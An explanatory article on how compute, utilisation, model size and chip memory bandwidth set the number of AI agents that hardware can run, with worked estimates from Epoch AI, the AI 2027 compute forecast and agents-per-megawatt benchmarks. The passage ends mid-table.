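# How AI-designed chips and more efficient AI software could multiply the number of AI workers that given compute can run

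## What it means to run more AIs on the same compute

An AI worker is one running AI system doing a task, such as repairing a program or searching a set of papers. The number that can work at once depends on how much computing hardware there is and how much of it each one uses. Adding hardware takes money, electric power and factory time. Reducing how much each AI uses can take far less of these, and AI systems now help to write the code that runs AI models and to design the chips. AI research could therefore increase the number of AI workers even where no more chips, power or money are available.

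### Compute, tokens and copies

Compute means computing hardware and the calculations it can do. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that make up an AI model's calculations. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a set of hardware projections that accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Analysts use the H100 as a standard unit, expressing a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute.

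A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers and takes a large amount of computation. Inference is the use of the finished model, which takes in text and produces more of it one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. Inference doesn't change the weights, so any suitable machine can load the same file of weights and do the same work, whereas a trained person can't be copied. *Train once, deploy many*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that developers train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Once training ends, the training chips can run copies of the model.

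An AI worker is one session with a model, and many sessions can usually share one loaded copy of the model's weights. Each session has its own KV cache, the stored record of its earlier tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) analyzes a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and ideal hardware, total output keeps rising until about 870 sessions share the rack. Doubling the number of racks roughly doubles the number of AI workers.

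### Counting AIs

Take the peak speed of the chips that do inference and multiply it by the share of that speed they reach in practice. Divide the result by the compute one AI uses each second, and you have the number of AIs:

N = C × u ÷ (f × s)

N is the number of AIs running at once. C is the peak FLOP per second allocated to inference, which is less than the total for a company's whole fleet because training and experiments also use some of the chips. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025. Utilisation, u, is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, f is the FLOP needed for one token, and s is the number of tokens each AI produces per second.

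Of these, f is the easiest to estimate. Producing a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter used, so f is about twice the number of these active parameters. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion per token, so its f is roughly 64 billion FLOP, plus an amount that grows with the length of the session because each new token also requires computation over the earlier text.

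Utilisation is much harder. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips and found that the chips reached about 65% of peak speed in the stages where arithmetic is the bottleneck. Text generation is mostly limited by how fast data arrive from memory. The arithmetic units sit idle while they wait, so overall utilisation is far lower. Epoch AI assumed between 5% and 30% for OpenAI's fleet.

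For example, suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (C) at 10% utilisation (u), and runs a model with 50 billion active parameters, which needs 100 billion FLOP per token (f). The chip then generates 1,000 tokens per second. That is enough for about 29 AIs at 35 tokens per second each, which Epoch AI takes as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable. The chip would run 14 AIs at 5% utilisation and 86 at 30%.

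The formula is true by definition, but its terms are not independent. A better chip changes u as well as C. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026, the capacity of AI chips for agentic inference (long sessions in which an AI carries out a task by itself) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. For the same model, C therefore grew 2.6-fold and u, measured against that 8-bit peak, grew about 1.8-fold. There is reason for caution about the 4.6-fold figure. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, says that the figure comes from a calculation that assumes 262,000 tokens already in each session's KV cache, and that when Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivered only about half the calculated throughput.

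N counts sessions, and a session is an odd unit of labour. An AI that writes 35 tokens per second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day. To compare that with people, one needs a version of the formula in units of work:

human-equivalent workers = tokens per day ÷ tokens needed for one person's day of work

Tokens per day are N × s × 86,400, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Substituting the first formula into the second cancels s, so a fleet of slow AIs and a smaller fleet of fast ones count as the same number of human-equivalents if they produce the same number of tokens per day.

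Most of the uncertainty comes from the divisor, the number of tokens that equals a day of human work. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second uses software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for an hour's worth of human work on these tasks, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's. The H100 in the example produces 86 million tokens a day, so it does the work of anywhere from 11 to 360 people, on tasks the model can do at all. Estimates of today's whole AI workforce vary just as widely.

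### Four meanings of "given compute"

Suppose first that the chips stay fixed. Only more efficient software could then let them run more AIs, because a better chip design doesn't improve existing chips.

If electric power is fixed instead, new chip designs matter, because an operator can replace old chips with ones that do more per watt. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while its compute grew from about 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Compute per gigawatt therefore rose by a factor of roughly 1.7 in two years, though the estimate is imprecise because the figures are rounded. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, now directly measures how many coding agents a system can support per megawatt. Its test replays the agents'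 recorded work and requires each agent to start promptly and maintain a set output speed.

The number of AIs that a fixed budget can run depends on prices as well as engineering. Dean put the total cost of owning one H100-equivalent at $50,000 in 2023 and projected $15,000 for 2027. Costs can also differ between buyers in the same year. He estimated that in 2024 Google spent about $22,000 on servers per H100-equivalent and Microsoft about $39,000, and he attributes the gap to Google's use of its own chips.

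Factory output can also be the limit, if the world can make only so much silicon, memory and packaging in a year. In that case, per-chip comparisons overstate the gains from new designs. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to reach six times the speed of an H100, but with about 2.4 times the silicon. The design and the newer manufacturing process together would therefore let the same factories produce about 2.5 times as much computing power, a gain spread over three years.

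Software raises N in all four cases, because a smaller f or a larger u helps whatever the bottleneck is. However, software that stores and multiplies numbers in 4 bits reaches its full speed only on chips with circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which the GB200 has but the H100 lacks.

### From research to more AIs

The claim is that AI systems could multiply the number of AI workers by doing research that lowers the compute each AI needs or raises what a chip delivers. The added AIs could then do more of this research.

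The mechanisms affect different parts of the formulas, and only some of them help with chips that are already running. In the table below, a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in a single pass.

| Mechanism | Term it changes | Works on installed chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model that does the same work | f falls | Yes |
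| Faster kernels, better grouping of sessions | u rises | Yes |
| Speculative decoding | u rises | Yes |
| Numbers with fewer bits | C rises, and often u, since there is less data to move | Partly: C rises only if the chip supports the format |
| Fewer tokens for the same task | Tokens per person's day fall; N stays the same | Yes |
| Chip with more arithmetic units | C rises | No |
| Chip with more memory bandwidth | u rises | No |

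*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, separates software from hardware in the same way. Its software loop holds the number of chips constant, and could sustain itself if doubling the research effort at least doubled the quality of the algorithms. In its hardware loop, AI workers earn revenue that pays for more and better chips. Much of that second loop is growth in compute rather than better use of existing compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) claims that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year, but that figure also includes growth in compute, because it multiplies efficiency gains by growth in the hardware available for inference.

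AI researchers also need compute for their experiments, and running more researchers on the same compute doesn't provide more compute for experiments. Dean projected that by late 2027 a leading company would use about 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for the experiments they design.

### More, faster or more capable

Suppose research doubles efficiency, so that the H100 in the example does twice as many useful FLOP per second. It could then run about 57 AIs instead of 29, run the same 29 at 70 tokens per second, or run 29 copies of a model with twice the active parameters, which will be more capable if trained well. The operator can also split the gain among these options, but cannot get the full doubling in all three. Forecasts that quote several advantages together are therefore worth checking for double counting. For example, *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by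 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says that the resources used to train an advanced AI can run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but the number of instances and their speed both draw on the same C.

Making each AI faster also reduces the number of AIs by more than the formula first suggests. Dean calculated both extremes for 1,000 hypothetical inference chips in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. In the first case, each chip holds one copy of the model, shared by 440 sessions, for a total of 440,000 AIs. To generate one token for every session, a chip must read 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of KV caches. At 720 terabytes per second, it can do this 45 times a second, so each AI gets 45 tokens per second. In the second case, each copy is spread over ten chips and shared by only ten sessions. The ten chips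 together read 7,200 terabytes per second and need to read only 5.3 terabytes per token, so each AI gets 1,350 tokens per second, but there are only 1,000 AIs.

The fast arrangement makes each AI 30 times faster but runs only 1/440 as many, so total output drops by a factor of about 15. The chips and the model stay the same, but u falls because each reading of the weights serves ten sessions instead of 440. Dean also assumes that the links between the ten chips never cause delays, so the real drop in output would probably be larger.

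Training gives developers another way to trade capability against the number of AIs they can run. Epoch AI describes a range over which developers can swap training compute for inference compute at the same performance. In earlier work it estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that ten times more training compute reduces inference compute about tenfold. Developers use extra training to save inference when they train a small model for unusually long, or on the outputs of a larger one. The extra training happens once and every copy then takes less compute to run, but because this gain uses up training compute, it doesn't come from research alone. Developers make the opposite trade when they let a model reason at length, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. This improves results but uses more tokens per task, so the same compute can handle fewer tasks at once.

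*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists much the same options but favours capability, arguing that a given number of smarter AIs will often achieve more than twice as many AIs of the old quality would. It cites human science, where the best researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues. It is unclear how far this analogy applies to copies of one model. Epoch AI also notes that more training compute can typically make up for less inference compute, or the reverse, over only a few orders of magnitude.

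## How many AI workers today's compute can run

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million human-equivalent AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Like every other count of AI workers, this figure holds only for tasks the AIs can do, so 7 million AI workers that can debug a program but can't run a warehouse don't replace 7 million employees.

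### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate OpenAI's fleet at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, give or take 300,000. It assigned 44% of these, or about 480,000, to inference. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed, so 480,000 of them at peak speed would do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a day. Real chips fall well short of their peak, so Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 5% to 30% and arrived at around 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

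The next step is to divide by the FLOP needed for one token. OpenAI's leading model at the time was GPT-5, and Epoch AI guessed that it had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. At two FLOP per parameter, each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the fleet can produce somewhere between 17 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. (Epoch AI rounds the lower figure down to 10 trillion.)

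Epoch AI also estimated GPT-5's daily token output from demand. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, they would send about 4 billion a day by September. If the average message took 4,000 tokens, and other companies' software used a quarter as many tokens as ChatGPT did, GPT-5 was generating around 20 trillion tokens a day. The tokens per message and the other companies' usage are both assumptions, so this estimate is not much firmer than the first. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and took a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. As a rough check, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in mid-2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

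### From tokens to people

If a person's day is worth 240,000 tokens, the figure from the speed of human thought, then 19 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to about 80 million people. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth exactly as much as a token of human thought, and there's no particular reason it should be.

METR's timed software tasks avoid this assumption because they show how many tokens GPT-5 actually used. At 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day of human work, the same 19 trillion tokens could run 2.4 million to 24 million workers. But the tasks all involve software. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think while doing the same job. The number of workers would therefore be much higher for translation.

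Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million AI workers combines both conversions. It is well within the range from METR's tasks and far below the 80 million from thinking speed. The interval around it is very wide because the uncertainties multiply. Estimates of daily output span roughly a factor of ten, and estimates of the tokens in a person's day span a factor of 33.

The number of sessions needed to supply 7 million human-equivalents depends on how fast each session runs. At 35 tokens per second, the slow but acceptable speed used earlier, generating 19 trillion tokens a day would take about 6.3 million sessions running around the clock. At 100 tokens per second, it would take 2.2 million.

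OpenAI already uses its inference chips to answer ChatGPT users and run other companies' software, so it could move all 7 million AI workers to other tasks only by cutting those customers off. Still, the scale matters for research, because Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, many of whom are not researchers. But 7 million is less than a hundredth of the world's workforce.

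### Why counting brains gives a smaller number

Some earlier work divided the available compute by the computing power of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day, and OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough for about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. The 500 appears to be a mistake, because Epoch AI's estimate of seven million workers is only 70 times 100,000.

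Some of the remaining gap comes from working hours. The brain calculation assumes 24 hours of thinking per person each day, whereas the token calculations assume eight. Using eight hours for both triples the brain-based count to about 350,000 and shrinks the gap from 70-fold to 20-fold.

The rest comes from how much computation each method allows for a person's day of work. Epoch AI's central figures, 10²⁵ FLOP and 19 trillion tokens, imply about 530 billion FLOP per token. The table uses that ratio to convert all the methods to the same units. The middle column is calculated from Epoch AI's inputs and doesn't appear in its post.

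| What counts as a person's day | FLOP per person per day | Workers on 10²⁵ FLOP a day |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens (thinking speed) | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 80 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens (METR's tasks) | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁸ | 24 million to 2.4 million |
| Eight hours of a brain | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 350,000 |
| 24 hours of a brain | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 116,000 |

To produce text at the pace of human thought, GPT-5 would use about 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, less than 1/200 of the figure for the brain. A brain also sees, controls a body and keeps learning during the job, and the brain figure includes the compute for all of this, whether or not the task needs it.

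The token counts describe what GPT-5 used on work it could already do, while the brain count is a guess at what an AI might need if it could do everything a person can and was no more efficient than a brain. If the tasks that AIs can't do yet need much bigger models or much longer reasoning, the number of workers per chip on those tasks will fall towards the brain figure. Nobody knows whether that will happen, and the 10¹⁵ figure is very uncertain, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

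### Updating the count

OpenAI's fleet has grown a great deal since the October 2025 estimate. In September 2026, Epoch AI published figures for the compute, owned or rented, that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. They total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed its electric power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity to chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales, then dividing the added power by what each type of chip draws once installed in a server. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

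The other figures are less certain. Anthropic's comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a rival and so not a neutral source, told its investors how much power Anthropic had. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI lab rather than to advertising, recommendations or cloud customers.

The last column of the table below scales Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers in proportion to compute, assuming that each developer uses half of its fleet for inference. Epoch AI has not published the resulting worker counts.

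| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Human-equivalent workers if half the fleet runs AIs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4 million |
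| All five | 6.1 million | 45 million |

Half is about right for OpenAI, because Epoch AI reports a roughly even split between inference and research in 2025. Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training that year, so the 9 million is the number of workers it could have run with a different allocation. OpenAI's figure excludes the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. These may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, enough for another 6 million workers.

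A more important problem is that the rescaling keeps the 2025 figures for model size, utilisation and tokens per day of work, all of which have surely changed. It also carries over an interval whose top is 750 times its bottom. H100-equivalents are also an awkward unit for counting AI workers. Epoch AI converts each chip by its peak 8-bit speed, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026), but two chips with the same peak can differ widely in how many agents they serve. Direct tests of agents per megawatt would therefore be a better basis for a count once enough systems have been tested.

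The five developers use less than half of the world's AI chips. The rest run recommendation systems, image and video models, and open language models, among other things. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were operating. If every operating chip ran something like GPT-5 instead, the same arithmetic would give roughly 175 to 230 million workers. The actual number is unlikely to approach this ceiling, since most owners want to use their chips for other work.

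The 2026 figures will be higher. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent the year before, and Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple. That would raise OpenAI's potential AI workers from 13 million to about 40 million by the end of the year, even with no improvement in efficiency. Some of the growth at individual companies comes from renting chips from other AI companies, which doesn't raise the total. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which increases Anthropic's potential workers and reduces SpaceXAI's by the same number.

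OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and their compute has been growing faster than the total. If they start at 20% and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the total (for example, quadrupling each year while the total triples), they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can add chips only as fast as the industry makes them, and any growth in the number of AIs beyond what those chips allow will have to come from efficiency.

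### A forecast for 2027

The best-known projection of an AI research workforce comes from the scenario *AI 2027*. In the summary of the scenario's compute forecast, Dean expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

For the forecast to hold, the company must have about 15 million H100-equivalents, so that 6% comes to roughly a million. It must also have about 10,000 inference chips of its own design, each with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Its best model must also shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while improving from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human.

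Dean's hardware forecast has held up well so far. He projected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had sold. He also projected that the leading company would average 7 million in early 2027, which OpenAI would reach if its fleet quadrupled in 2026 as it did in 2025. His forecast that the model will shrink is much more speculative. He assumes that AIs will by then be doing most of the research needed to shrink it, so the forecast partly presupposes the feedback loop whose strength is in question. He calls the section that supplies the 6% "a best guess not an informed forecast".

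The forecast contains two different estimates. Dean's quarterly table has 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens per second in the last quarter of 2027. The other estimate, a million copies at 50 times human speed (he uses 500 words per second), would produce about 2.6 times as many tokens in total. The larger figure fits his assumptions better, because the compute budget grows 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last while the model shrinks to a fifth of its size. Together, these changes could raise output about twelvefold, but output in the table rises less than fourfold.

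The number of people the forecast equates to again depends on the conversion method. A million AIs working around the clock at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 150 million people working eight-hour days. Dividing the same output by the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks gives between 7 million and 72 million people. A better model might use fewer tokens for the same work, or more tokens on harder problems.

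### Agents that companies report running

AI companies have begun to publish counts of the agents they use. Anthropic released some in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Agents on other platforms would add to the total. Dean's table lists ten times as many, 300,000 copies, for the first quarter of 2027, and Dean expects each to be better at programming than any human.

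If each of Anthropic's agents wrote 35 tokens per second nonstop, together they would produce about 91 billion tokens a day. That is enough for roughly 11,000 to 113,000 human-equivalents at GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks. The real number could be higher if the agents write faster, or lower if they wait much of the time for programs to finish. Either way, it is a small fraction of the millions that the company's whole fleet could support.

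OpenAI instead measures how long agents run. It reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of an agent running, for every human workday. Before June, total agent time was still below total human time. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth spent more than $7,000. An agent-workday can be worth much less than a human workday. At 35 tokens per second, an agent writes about a million tokens in eight hours, which on METR's tasks would be worth between an eighth of a human workday and slightly more than one.

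Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain why Anthropic had 30,000 agents on that platform and not a million. If each agent used an entire H100, together they would need about 2.5% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Long sessions with a large model can take more, but even five H100s per agent would come to only 13%, and Anthropic has added a lot of compute since then. Customers and experiments compete for the same chips. People also have to find work for the agents and supervise it. According to Mint, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision,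 and was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

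## What limits how many AIs a chip can serve

A chip generating text spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so the number of AIs it can serve depends mainly on how much data it must fetch for each token and how fast its memory delivers that data.

### Prefill and decode

To serve a request, the chip first processes the prompt and stores the results in the session's KV cache (prefill). It then writes the answer one token at a time (decode), fetching the active weights and the KV cache from memory for each token.

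Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each stored in one byte and all used for every token. It runs on a chip that fetches 8 terabytes per second from memory and performs 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. During prefill, the chip already has every token of the prompt, so it can fetch a block of weights once and use it for all of them. Fetching all 100 GB of weights takes 12.5 milliseconds. Processing an 8,000-token prompt requires 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which takes 400 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

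Decode can't process tokens together this way, because each new token depends on the one before. With a single session, the chip fetches all 100 GB to write one token. The fetch still takes 12.5 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes only 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means serving many sessions together. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for the next token of every session in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives the batch size at which the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights:

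b* = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, C is the chip's peak FLOP per second and B is its memory bandwidth. The model's size cancels out. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic and fetches 3.3 terabytes per second, so b* is about 300 sessions. As long as the KV caches are small, adding a session barely slows the others until the chip reaches b*. Beyond that point, each extra session slows down all the others.

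Long sessions have large caches, though, and batching does little to reduce how much cache data the chip must read per session, because each session has its own cache. A chip serving fifty sessions has to fetch fifty caches at every step.

Models that use only some of their parameters for each token also get less out of batching. Most of their weights are in blocks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Different tokens use different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of them. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, then by Erdil's formula a single session fetches about 3% of the expert weights per step, 32 sessions fetch 64%, and 100 sessions fetch 96%. The chip still does arithmetic with only a few experts for each token, so these models need much larger batches to keep its arithmetic units busy.

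### A worked example

Now give each session on the example chip a 2 GB cache, and give the chip 250 GB of memory. With 50 sessions, each step fetches 100 GB of weights and 100 GB of caches. That takes 25 milliseconds, so each session gets 40 tokens per second. Other batch sizes give other speeds:

| Sessions | Data fetched per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
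|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 GB | 12.8 ms | 78 | 78 |
| 16 | 132 GB | 16.5 ms | 61 | 970 |
| 50 | 200 GB | 25 ms | 40 | 2,000 |
| 75 | 250 GB | 31.3 ms | 32 | 2,400 |

Going from one session to 16 slows each session by about a fifth and raises total output twelvefold. Going from 50 to 75 slows each session by another fifth but raises total output by only 20%, because by then the chip spends most of its time fetching caches. Even with unlimited memory, total output could not exceed 4,000 tokens per second, because each token requires fetching a 2 GB cache and the chip can fetch only 4,000 of them per second.

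To find the number of sessions at a chosen speed, work out how much data the chip can fetch per step, subtract the weights, and divide by the size of a cache:

sessions = (B ÷ v − W) ÷ K

where v is the speed of each session in tokens per second, W is the size of the weights and K is the size of one cache. If software halves the cache to 1 GB, the chip can serve 100 sessions at 40 tokens per second instead of 50. The operator could also keep 50 sessions and run them at 53 tokens per second, but total output would then rise by only a third.

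Halving the weights instead would allow 75 sessions at the original speed. Doubling the memory bandwidth would allow 150, three times the original number, because reading the weights would take no more bandwidth than before and all the extra could go to reading caches. The chip would need 400 GB of memory to serve that many sessions. Doubling the arithmetic speed would add no sessions.

Arithmetic isn't the limit here. One hundred sessions need 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per step for the weights, which takes 5 of the 25 milliseconds. The calculations over each session's earlier text add less than a millisecond in a typical design. Adding more sessions doesn't make arithmetic the limit, because each one adds 0.125 milliseconds of fetching and only about 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic. Each session's cache would have to shrink below about 0.4 GB before arithmetic could become the bottleneck. Arithmetic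 is the bottleneck for some models. Erdil points out that DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, keeps a heavily compressed cache and does about four times as much arithmetic to use it, so arithmetic tends to limit its speed in long sessions.

An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all 80 GB of its memory. If every session is always writing at more than about 41 tokens per second, the chip can't read all of its memory for each token, so adding more wouldn't let it serve more sessions. Capacity matters more when some agents are waiting for a program to finish, because a waiting agent needs no bandwidth but its cache still takes up space.

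Operators could delete the caches of waiting agents, but rebuilding them takes a lot of computation. *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes AgentX, a test the firm built from 393 recorded sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. An agent sends its whole history again at every turn, so the median request had 142,016 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. Processing that input from scratch would occupy the whole example chip for at least seven seconds, while writing the output in a batch of 50 would take about a fifth of a second of chip time. Many systems therefore move idle caches to the server's ordinary memory and fetch them back when the agent resumes, which can be faster than recomputing them.

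### Delays between chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, so operators split them over several. This also makes each session faster, because each chip fetches only part of the weights. However, the chips have to combine their partial results after each matrix multiplication before they can start the next. Erdil counts four of these exchanges in each layer of a standard model, so Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, needs 320 exchanges, one after another, for each token.

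In a simplified version of Erdil's model, splitting the weights over n chips gives

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√n − 1) + W ÷ (n × B)

The first term is the time chips spend exchanging data. Each exchange involves roughly √n chips, and passing data from one chip to the next takes about a microsecond in each of two rounds. The second term is the time to fetch the weights.

At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3 70B has 140 GB of weights. When the model is spread over 26 H100s, each token takes 1.6 milliseconds for fetching weights and 2.6 milliseconds for exchanging data between chips, which gives 234 tokens per second. Adding chips beyond 26 makes the model slower. With 100 chips, fetching takes only 0.4 milliseconds but the exchanges take 5.8, and the speed drops to about 160 tokens per second.

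For large models, this formula implies that halving the delay between chips raises the top speed by nearly 60%, while doubling memory bandwidth raises it by about 25%. Erdil concludes that the delays limit speed more than bandwidth does. He also derives a rule of thumb that top speed falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well, with best times per token of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

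The delays also make forecasts of very fast AIs more doubtful. In Dean's fast arrangement for 2027, ten chips serve ten sessions at 1,350 tokens per second each, spending all of the time fetching data. If the model had 100 layers, the exchanges would add 1.7 milliseconds per token by the simplified formula. Each AI would then write about 400 tokens per second, unless the links between chips also became much faster.

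Erdil's full model includes the time to start each operation, which on an H100 is about 6.8 microseconds per exchange and 4 per kernel. Over 320 exchanges, these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds, so an 80-layer model couldn't exceed about 290 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory. Speculative decoding gets around this limit by producing more than one token per pass of the large model.

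The full model also accounts for the limited bandwidth between chips. In reality, running at top speed costs far more than the simplified version's estimate of about three times the lowest possible cost per token, because the amount of data the chips exchange grows with the batch, and fast setups have to use small batches. The table compares Erdil's fastest setups, which serve a single session, with those he calculates to be the best value. All use H100s, 8-bit weights and speculative decoding.

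| Model | Fastest setup | Best-value setup | Sessions per chip at best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 tokens per second on 24 chips | 107 tokens per second for 136 sessions on 7 chips | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 on 48 chips | 61 for 58 sessions on 8 chips | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 on 14 chips | 116 for 247 sessions on 54 chips | 5 |

The fastest setups roughly double the speed of each AI but cut the number running at once by nearly all. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because a few more sessions would slow the two Llama models only slightly. Which setup is the best value depends on how much customers will pay for speed. Erdil represented this with an exponent chosen to fit the speeds providers were offering, though the paper gives it as 3 in the text and 4 beside the results.

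Measurements also show a steep trade-off. SemiAnalysis tested AMD's MI355X chip with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger successor to DeepSeek-V3. The chip processed 67,322 tokens per second when each user received 59, but only 5,842 when each received 166. Each AI therefore wrote 2.8 times as fast, while the chip processed less than a tenth as many tokens in total. This ratio is more informative than the totals themselves, which are so high that they must include prompt tokens, most of them read from the cache. The number of agents the chip could serve must have fallen by a factor of 12 to 32, depending on how much of their time the agents spend waiting for tools.

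### Counting agents per megawatt

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes the company's agents-per-megawatt test, which replays sessions of AI agents fixing problems in public software projects. Three open models, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5, produced the sessions, according to the company's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. The sessions run up to 200 turns, and each request has 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens, with an average of about 27,000. The replay pauses, typically for about a second, wherever the original agent used a tool.

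Systems may use the same techniques as commercial services, including cache reuse, speculative decoding, and separate chips for prefill and decode. Using separate chips can make a large difference because if the example chip stopped decoding to process an 8,000-token prompt, each of its 50 running sessions would lose 16 steps.

At launch in June 2026, the benchmark set three speed tiers for DeepSeek V4 Pro: 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second. Three quarters of requests had to reach the tier's speed, and 95% had to receive their first token within 10 seconds in the slowest tier, 5 in the middle one and 3 in the fastest. The test doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then searched for the largest number that passed. Artificial Analysis kept the test sessions private so vendors couldn't tune their systems to them.

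Nvidia published these launch results for the slowest tier:

| System | Agents per chip | Agents per megawatt | Who tuned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 (Blackwell generation), in a 72-chip rack | 57.5 | 61,400 | Nvidia |
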